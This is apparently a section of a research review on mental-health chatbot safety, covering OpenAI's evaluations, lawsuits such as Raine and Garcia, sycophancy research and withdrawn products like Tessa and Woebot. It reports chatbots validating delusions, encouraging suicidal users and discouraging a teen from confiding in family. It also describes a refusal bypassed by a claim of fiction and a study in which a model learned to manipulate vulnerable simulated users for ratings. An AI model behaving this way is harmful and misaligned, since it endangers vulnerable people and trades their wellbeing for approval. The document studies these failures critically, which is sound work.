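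OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real conversations fell by 65% for both suicide and self-harm and other serious mental health symptoms, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. The company used the same guides to train the model and to measure its progress, so the automated scores partly reflect how well the model learned OpenAI's own rules. Experts who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o also found improvements, but smaller ones. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score above 90% means close agreement with OpenAI's standard, which not all clinicians share.

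The measured gain also depends on how replies are scored. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of safe replies to messages about suicidal intent rose from 87% to 93%. This gain is smaller than in the table because the test checked only whether replies broke OpenAI's content rules.

OpenAI acknowledged that long conversations were particularly challenging. It built a new test from long conversations that were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company had also begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which apply its safety rules more consistently, and planned to let users add trusted contacts. A trusted contact could solve part of the follow-up problem, because a friend can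 check on the person the next day.

These figures are all for models that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains in hard conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the user's intention. OpenAI also tested the model with "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. This addresses two of the weakest points in escalation, which are risk that builds slowly and chatbots that start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. For users under 18, Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

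A small outside test had the opposite result. According to *Introducing CARE*, by the journaling app maker Rosebud, GPT-6 Astra failed critically in 18% of 50 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4%. Claude Opus 5 failed in 8% and Grok 4.7 in none. The difference between the OpenAI models, nine failures against two, is borderline statistically significant. Six other models each failed in exactly 20% of runs, which would happen if each failed one of five scenarios every time, so the ranking may depend on a few prompts. OpenAI's tests are much broader, but the company designed and graded them itself. The conflicting results are a reason for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

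OpenAI has also broadened what it tests. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, which covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include this benchmark and tests in which simulated users push the model towards bad replies. If OpenAI keeps the tests the same between releases, outsiders will be able to check whether a new model is worse than the one it replaces.

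### Does a referral lead people to get help?

None of these tests and audits measured whether anyone called the number. A referral counted as a success if it appeared on the screen, but it can only protect someone who uses it. Stamatis and colleagues call for research on how safety measures affect whether people seek help and whether they keep using the chatbot.

The number of people who reach help depends on every step:

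people helped = people at risk × share detected × share referred × share who make contact

If a detector finds 95% of 1,000 people at risk, and a chatbot refers 65% of those found, as in Scale AI's tests, about 620 people get a referral. If one in five of them contacts the service, a rate chosen for illustration, that is 124 people. A perfect detector would raise this to 130. Referring everyone the original detector found would raise it to 190, and persuading three in ten of those referred to make contact would raise it to 185. Most technical work is on detection, but improving detection would help the least in this example.

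A person may not call a crisis line because, for example, they waited too long on a previous call, fear that the police will come, or turned to a chatbot to avoid talking to someone. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot loses marks if it gives resources without addressing what might stop the person from using them. Asking "What would make it hard to call?" may work better than repeating the number, but this needs testing.

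A company could test which referrals connect people to help by randomly assigning different forms to users who had agreed to take part in research. Some would get the usual helpline number, and others a button that starts a call or text while the chatbot continues the conversation until somebody answers. Nobody would get less than the current standard of care. With the helpline's cooperation, the company could count completed contacts, and it could ask users a few days later whether they had spoken to anyone. A completed call would not prove that the person was safer, but it would be a much closer measure of safety than whether the chatbot displayed a phone number.

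## What serious harms have been linked to general assistants and companion chatbots?

Families and users have linked chatbots to suicides, to episodes of delusion and mania, and to emotional dependence that crowded out other relationships. The most detailed evidence comes from lawsuits, which quote months of conversations with people in danger. This evidence is one-sided because the plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for any of these harms.

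### Suicide

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleges that he became obsessed with the chatbot and sent it many messages about suicidal thoughts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

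In the conversations that Garcia's lawyers quote, the chatbot responded to the danger but never steered the boy towards help. When he mentioned suicide, the character objected but stayed in its role as a lover who could not bear to lose him. Later it allegedly asked whether he had a plan, as a counsellor would, but when he expressed doubts, it replied that they were not a good reason to hold back. In their last exchange, he wrote of coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the chatbot never said it was an AI or that he needed to talk to a human.

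In the last exchange, the chatbot may have failed to interpret a metaphor. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* that language models struggle with subtext, and write that this partly contributed to a teenager's death after a long series of chatbot conversations. This is a reasonable reading of such logs, but no court has established it.

Character.AI said it cared deeply about users' safety and had added a pop-up that directs people to a suicide helpline. In court it argued that product liability law covers tangible goods, not software, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, bars the suit. The company made both arguments without disputing what the chatbot wrote.

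On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the case proceed. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", though she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive that output. She let the claims against Google continue partly because of its alleged role in providing the technical infrastructure, according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google strongly disagreed and said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

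A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. The ruling therefore did not decide what caused the boy's death, but it did establish, for this case, that a family could sue over a chatbot's design as it might over a faulty car. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. A higher court might have revisited that analysis, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms.

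#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the *First Amended Complaint* filed by their lawyers, Edelson PC, quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length. The parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was telling it about loneliness and emotional numbness by late autumn. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. The quoted reply told him that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch" and did not suggest that he talk to anyone.

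By March 2025 he was allegedly telling ChatGPT about suicide attempts and sending it photographs of his injuries. Its replies often mentioned help. The complaint itself describes "gentle suggestions to reach out" and crisis resources, but alleges that ChatGPT then continued the conversation, including parts about methods. In one case ChatGPT first resisted a question and gave crisis resources, then answered after he said he was creating a fictional character.

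The most troubling allegations concern moments when the boy was close to involving another person. After he had a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to her. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". Many chatbots fail at the last steps of escalation because they never offer a human contact. If the quotations are accurate and complete, ChatGPT went further by discouraging contact that the boy himself had proposed.

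OpenAI's moderation software scores messages for signs of self-harm. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but ChatGPT never ended a session or set off an emergency procedure.

When few users are at risk, most alarms about self-harm are false. That is a good reason not to act drastically on a single flag, but it doesn't justify ignoring 23 confident flags on one account. If the scores mean what they appear to, at least 20 of those 23 messages concerned self-harm. ChatGPT's memory had also allegedly recorded that the user was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The company's systems held the information needed to recognise the danger, but nothing combined it and passed it to a person.

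In the complaint, the lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by the boy and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts are weaker evidence because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than its users, and a reply that names a suicide helpline could count as a mention.

The parents blame OpenAI's decisions as well as the model's errors. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The boy's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The timing is consistent with the parents' account, but also with a worsening illness that made him write more. A flat refusal is not clearly safer, since a person who gets only a refusal may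 stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI could have kept the instruction to listen while forbidding any discussion of methods with a user who had disclosed a suicide attempt.

OpenAI published a blog post on its safeguards the day the parents sued. The company said its priority was to make sure that ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse" (quoted in Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). It also acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training can degrade over a long conversation.

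OpenAI's formal answer in November 2025 was much more combative. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that the boy had broken its terms by using the service without parental consent and bypassing its protections. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

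The complaint partly supports the point about his history, because it quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The 100 referrals are a weaker defence than they seem. If both sides' figures are right, ChatGPT referred him to help about once for every four messages the software flagged. Each referral would have passed a test that checks whether a helpline number appears on the screen.

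#### Later cases

Most of the later suits against OpenAI involve adults, but some involve teenagers. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after conversations that, his father says, convinced him that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If so, a program that scans for words about self-harm could easily have missed the danger. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

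### Delusions and mania

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence against it. Mania is a period of unusually high energy, little sleep and often grand ideas, and it can include delusions. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits about these conditions mainly allege that ChatGPT agreed with beliefs that a friend would have questioned.

The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025. They allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, July 2026) describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later died by suicide.

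Some plaintiffs had a mental illness before they used the chatbot. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) covers a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to take his life. His diagnosis makes it harder to show that the chatbot caused the episode. But it also makes the company's alleged fault harder to excuse, because such users are common enough that a company should expect them. Reese and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of people have a psychotic disorder. If that rate held among a billion users, 30 million of them would have one.

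Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional, is the plaintiff in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). Press reports say he had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness when he came to believe he had made a breakthrough in physics, and that he later needed hospital treatment for mania.

#### What clinicians have found

Doctors, who unlike lawyers are not seeking damages, have also begun to publish cases. In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which reassured her that she was not crazy. She recovered with treatment but fell ill again some months later. The doctors read her chat logs, which most case reports lack. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking a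 prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis, so it is unclear from this case how much the chatbot contributed.

In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is about seven in 10,000, but the true rate of harm could be higher or lower. Staff were not instructed to ask about chatbots, so the records probably miss many cases. But a doctor's note that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT does not prove that ChatGPT made it worse. Some patients in the same records used chatbots for company or for information about their illness, apparently without harm.

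*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Jared Moore and colleagues, examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots often presented themselves as sentient, and did so much more in longer conversations. This fits the idea that long conversations are dangerous, but it does not show what causes the link. A chatbot that claims to have feelings may keep a person talking, or a person who is already captivated may talk for longer and ask about its feelings. All 19 people came forward because they believed they had been harmed, so the logs cannot show how common such conversations are.

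Reese and colleagues defined what a safe reply to a person with psychosis would contain. They rewrote clinical case descriptions as 16 messages from people with delusions or hallucinations, and collected replies from four 2025-era models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions for judging the replies. A reply fails if it validates or builds on the delusion, but also if it challenges the belief, labels the person as ill, gives practical advice or doesn't suggest professional help.

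Few replies meet these criteria. If a man writes that his neighbours are sending messages through his television, agreeing with him strengthens the belief, and telling him it is impossible may send him looking for proof. A reply that meets the criteria would acknowledge how frightening this must be and encourage him to see a doctor. Clinicians would not all set the same limits on challenging a belief, since CBT for psychosis includes gentle questioning, but a therapist does that within a relationship and can see how the patient reacts.

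Two people applied the criteria with substantial agreement (0.80 out of 1), and the best language model agreed with their joint verdicts almost as well (0.75). Developers could therefore run these checks on a large scale. But the test used single messages, while the delusions in the lawsuits allegedly grew over weeks.

### Emotional dependence

Dependence is the least well defined of these harms. It has no agreed threshold, and much of the evidence treats it as a step towards more serious harm. The Raine complaint, a typical example, alleges that by March the boy was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and that he told it nobody else knew about his suicide attempts. In her Senate testimony, Garcia criticised memory features for building up "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

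States make similar claims about ordinary teenagers. Arizona's suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI replied that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information or practical tasks.

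Average use can hide a small group of heavy users. If one teenager in 100 spent four hours a day on ChatGPT, that group would add only 2.4 minutes to teenagers' average daily use. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance, which suggests that the problem is rare but affects more than a million people. The four-week ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI could not establish whether the chatbot creates this reliance.

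### Where the lawsuits stand

The private suits against OpenAI are mostly in California's state courts. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them so that one judge can manage the shared questions before trial. This step is procedural and does not bear on the merits of the claims. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by late July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

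In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

State governments have also sued chatbot companies under consumer protection laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In June, Florida's attorney general announced a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Florida alleges that the company ignored safety warnings and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe.

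Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight complaints are therefore not eight independent investigations. The states mainly claim that OpenAI deceived the public about safety. They can win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so their suits are easier to win than a family's but will reveal less about causes.

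California followed in November with a suit accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit focuses less on users' mental health than the other states' suits do.

OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier cases. It says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and consults outside experts. AsiaOne notes that all the incidents in the eight states' suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teen version with stronger protections. Common Sense Media found in October that some of those protections did not work as intended.

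So far, judges have ruled only that some of these cases may continue. The Character.AI settlements ended the Garcia case before a jury could weigh the evidence, and KQED's 1 December report treats OpenAI's liability as an open question.

### How training on approval could cause these failures

The main proposed explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with and flattering the user ahead of the truth or the user's interests. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments. People compare or rate replies, a second program learns to predict those judgments, and the developers adjust the model to produce replies that the program scores highly. This teaches the model to be polite and useful, but because people also like agreement, it can reward the model for agreeing when it shouldn't. Reese and colleagues cite research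 in which models abandoned the correct answer to a maths question because the user disputed it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3 8B, talk to simulated users played by another language model. They trained Llama over several rounds on the simulated users' ratings of the conversations. Some conversations resembled therapy, and in others users asked for advice about things like drinking or drugs.

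The model learned to give harmful encouragement to simulated users who rewarded it. In the best-known example, it told a fictional man recovering from methamphetamine addiction, who was struggling to stay alert at work, that he needed the drug to get through the week. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving well with almost everyone else.

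A simple calculation shows why training can produce such selective behaviour. Suppose that 98% of users give an honest reply 0.8 out of 1 on average and a harmfully agreeable one 0.4, while the other 2% give 0.3 and 0.9. The average ratings are then:

honest with everyone = 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

agreeable with everyone = 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.410

agreeable only with the 2% = 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

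Training for high average satisfaction favours the third policy, but the gain is so small that a developer tracking that average would notice almost nothing. Testing with typical users would probably reveal no problem either. The 2% would also report being very satisfied, which is a reason not to rely on users' ratings as evidence of safety.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The experiment used simulated users and a small model, and its training relied on user ratings far more directly than most commercial training does. It shows that training on user approval can teach a model to target vulnerable people, but not that any company's product has learned to. Still, the risk is not purely theoretical,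 since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

Long conversations and memory could make sycophancy worse. If a user suggests that he has discovered a new law of physics and the model calls the idea promising, that praise becomes part of the text the model uses to write its next reply. After 200 messages, most of that text may assume that the discovery is real. A new chat would normally start without that assumption, but a memory feature can carry it over. Memory can also protect people if the developer uses it to connect warning signs from separate conversations.

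Sycophancy does not explain everything alleged in the lawsuits. When a chatbot answers a dangerous question because the user says it is for a story, the main failure is losing track of what the user disclosed earlier. A less sycophantic model might still make that mistake.

### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

The number of known cases cannot show whether chatbots affect the risk of suicide, because some users would die by suicide anyway. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore compatible with either no effect or a serious one. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, there would be about 900 more deaths a year, far more than the number of lawsuits. There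 would be about 900 fewer if they lowered it by 1%, but nobody could identify the people saved.

Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem either, because vulnerable people seek out chatbots for company or as a substitute for therapy they can't get. Illness can also increase use. Someone in the early days of mania, for example, sleeps little and wants to talk about their many ideas at night, when no one else is available. The logs would show heavy use followed by a breakdown whether or not the chatbot had caused it.

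Researchers could get better data by linking records of chatbot use to health records, with users' consent. They could then compare each person's risk in the weeks after heavy use with the same person's risk at other times. This would remove the effect of stable traits, such as a family history of psychosis, but not the effect of an illness that is just beginning. They could also check whether symptoms or heavy use came first.

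Random assignment would provide the strongest evidence, and companies are well placed to use it because they can release a new feature to some users before others. They could randomly give some people an additional safeguard, such as a limit on how much earlier conversation influences a reply, and count psychiatric emergencies in both groups. If one person in 1,000 has such an emergency each year, a study would need about 1.6 million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. No university could recruit that many, but it is well under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

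A court hearing a family's case decides whether the product had a defect and whether that defect was a substantial cause of the person's death. It can decide this without knowing how chatbots affect the average user. An existing illness does not automatically rule out the defect as a substantial cause, since a product can make an ill person worse.

If authentic logs show that a model discussed suicide methods with a boy who had disclosed suicide attempts, that claiming to be writing fiction was enough to get past its refusal, or that it advised him against confiding in his mother, those are defects that need fixing even if he would have died anyway. The main uncertainty is whether the quotations are representative, which the full logs could resolve. A developer that holds the logs can also replay the conversations with its current model to see whether the faults remain.

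## Why were some products withdrawn?

Charities and companies have withdrawn mental health chatbots over bad replies, regulatory costs, a founder's doubts or lack of money, often for more than one of these reasons. Koko, for example, dropped its AI-drafted messages because simulated empathy felt empty. Few chatbots have closed because of proven harm to a user.

### Tessa as the researchers tested it

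Tessa, a scripted chatbot, grew out of Student Bodies, an online course that helps young women question the ideal of thinness. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but moderators cost too much for a programme meant to reach large numbers. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues describe how they gave part of the moderator's job to Tessa, which ran on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight short conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments.

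Even replies that people had written in advance could be harmful. When Tessa asked users what they liked about themselves, one wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user's "healthy eating goal" was not to eat, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The team rewrote that reply to praise the user less warmly, but it still ignored the plan not to eat.

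The researchers found these errors by reading transcripts. Seven reviewers went through more than 150,000 messages over six months, which took them 60 hours at most. After many corrections, they found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 lines of user comments.

The team then randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. According to *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more with Tessa, with effect sizes of 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six. Overall eating disorder symptoms also improved more at three months (0.29), but not at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had absorbed the thin ideal.

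The most promising result was that, at six months, the odds of still being free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high for Tessa's users as for people on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). For illustration, if 80% of the waiting list had stayed free of an eating disorder, roughly 90% of Tessa's users would have. Barr Taylor, one of the researchers, told MDedge that he was surprised by how well Tessa had worked.

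### Tessa as the public met it

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had helped fund Tessa, put it on its website in February 2022. The researchers had used a survey to screen out people who already seemed to have an eating disorder, and told them about other help, including NEDA's telephone helpline. But people with eating disorders could use Tessa on the website.

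NEDA then decided to close the helpline. Its six employees and about 200 volunteers had handled calls from nearly 70,000 people in a year, according to Morris's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (2023). Former workers called the closure a response to their decision to unionise, while NEDA blamed growing legal liability and longer waits. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said it had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline. But in March she had written to volunteers about "the changes from the Helpline to Tessa", which may explain why they thought Tessa was a replacement.

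On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her weight-loss tips, including a daily calorie limit, Michigan Public reported in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). She had told the chatbot about her eating disorder, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. A NEDA vice-president publicly called her account "a flat out lie" and deleted the comment after Maxwell produced screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots.

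#### Who knew about the change

NEDA first blamed an attack. Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% the week before, that "bad actors" had tried to trick Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had gone wrong. However, Maxwell had begun by asking Tessa an ordinary question. NPR had also reported the helpline's closure on 24 May, so some of the extra visitors may just have been curious.

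The vendor's explanation changed too. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that Thompson at first quoted Michiel Rauws, head of Cass, as saying the company was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had sent such advice. Rauws later told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, and that this was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson replied that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

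Both accounts could be true if the contract entitled NEDA to upgrades but did not require Cass to explain each one. Even so, NEDA had some warning in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws says those lines were scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, says they were not in the programme the team designed. If both are right, someone had also added to the script. Rauws also says that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson says she cannot identify the incident.

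The original version of Tessa contained an AI algorithm that only judged whether a user's message was positive or negative, which helped Tessa choose between replies that people had written. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. But the paper's example of a bad reply, the line about "great qualities", was scripted, and Chan and colleagues used the algorithm to help fix it. The 2022 upgrade was a much bigger change because it let software compose the replies.

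#### What a test of the new version could have found

The trial is weak evidence about the chatbot Maxwell used, because both its users and its replies had changed. Cass or NEDA needed to test the new feature separately, which would not have required another trial with 700 women.

A few dozen test questions about food and weight would probably have exposed the chatbot's weight-loss advice before release. Maxwell got such advice soon after asking an ordinary question, and a psychologist, Alexis Conason, got similar advice when she tried. General testing could have missed the fault because the 0.1% error rate is an average over every subject people raised. At that rate, a tester who sent 500 messages typical of ordinary use would have a 61% chance of seeing no error (0.999^500).

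Regular reading of transcripts could have found the problem later. At the researchers' pace, one person could have skimmed 25,000 messages in about ten hours. NEDA does not seem to have monitored Tessa closely, since Thompson told VentureBeat that 5,289 people had used it but told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 had.

Nobody knows how many people with eating disorders received the advice or whether it made any of them worse. Taking Tessa down protected people from the advice, but it also removed the eight scripted conversations that the trial had tested. The helpline was due to close two days later. NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, but neither gave a frightened person someone to talk to. Tessa could not have replaced the helpline even if it had worked perfectly; Fitzsimmons-Craft had told NPR that it was not a "listening ear" like the helpline.

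### Woebot: closing before clearance

Woebot's maker closed the app on 30 June 2025, about two months after announcing the decision. Woebot was one of the most studied chatbots in mental health, with trials in depression and addiction. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) lists funding rounds in which the company raised more than $107 million.

Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed its shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorisation, as Aguilar reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025). She did not cite an injury. The requirements were a problem even before Woebot tried to add generative AI, which raised another difficulty because the agency had not published guidance on how to test products based on language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut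 down* (2025) summarises her view that AI is moving faster than the agency can regulate it.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Woebot's programme for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up the review of promising devices but is not an approval. Woebot's apps for adults, adolescents and new mothers all carried a notice that the FDA had not evaluated or cleared them, according to DiMe's *Woebot Case Study*.

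Darcy's account is credible but may be incomplete, since a founder has reasons to blame slow regulators rather than weak demand. Aguilar also mentions the commercial difficulty of bringing a new kind of treatment to market, and a company with good sales might have afforded the regulatory work. Woebot's maker kept a team of nine to develop a new product that would avoid the agency's oversight, so if the rules were meant to produce better-tested chatbots, they seem to have had the opposite effect in this case.

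Woebot users could download their conversations until the app closed, and the company promised to anonymise their data after 31 July. In 2023 the company had signed a three-year partnership with an Ohio children's hospital network, under which clinicians in three rural communities recommended Woebot to teenagers with signs of depression or anxiety. The app closed well before the partnership was due to end.

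### Yara AI and Ash: closing before an accident

Yara AI was a generative therapy chatbot with a few thousand users. Its founders, the technology executive Joe Braidwood and the clinical psychologist Richard Stott, shut it down in November 2025. Braidwood says in Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) that nothing alarming ever happened on Yara. His account is only limited reassurance, because a few thousand users are too few to reveal rare harms and a small company might not hear about every event.

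Braidwood believes that AI can help with everyday stress but becomes dangerous when a user is in crisis or has deep trauma. There is no clear line between these groups, and a user can move from one to the other mid-conversation. Yara had two hidden modes, one for emotional support and one for directing people to other help as quickly as possible, but the founders did not think this was enough. Braidwood also argues that language models are poor at detecting small signs that build up over time. OpenAI's "safety context" partly addresses this, but a company with less than $1 million may find it harder to build something similar.

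OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide finally prompted Braidwood to withdraw Yara. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those people the chatbot harms. It could equally be a reason to keep a careful product open, because users who lose it may turn to a general assistant. Braidwood recognised this problem and published Yara's mode-switching software, along with templates for putting stricter limits on popular chatbots.

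Lack of money also contributed. Yara had run out of funds in July, and a new Illinois law against AI therapy made it harder to attract investors. But one venture capital fund was interested, and Braidwood says he was reluctant to pitch to it while he had these doubts. That makes his safety concerns more believable than if he had raised them only after every investor had refused.

In slides on the FDA's website, Slingshot AI presents Ash as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. In January 2026 the company told users in the United Kingdom that Ash would no longer be available because it might break the rules there, according to Aguilar's *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* (2026). Slingshot AI cited its legal position and not an injury, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that Ash is more dangerous than the chatbots still available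 in Britain.

### GPT-4o: one quick reversal and one slow farewell

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later. Users had posted examples of ChatGPT praising foolish and even dangerous ideas. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

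The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. As with Tessa, a product that people already relied on was changed without being tested for the problem that led to the withdrawal. OpenAI recovered much more easily because it could return users to the previous version.

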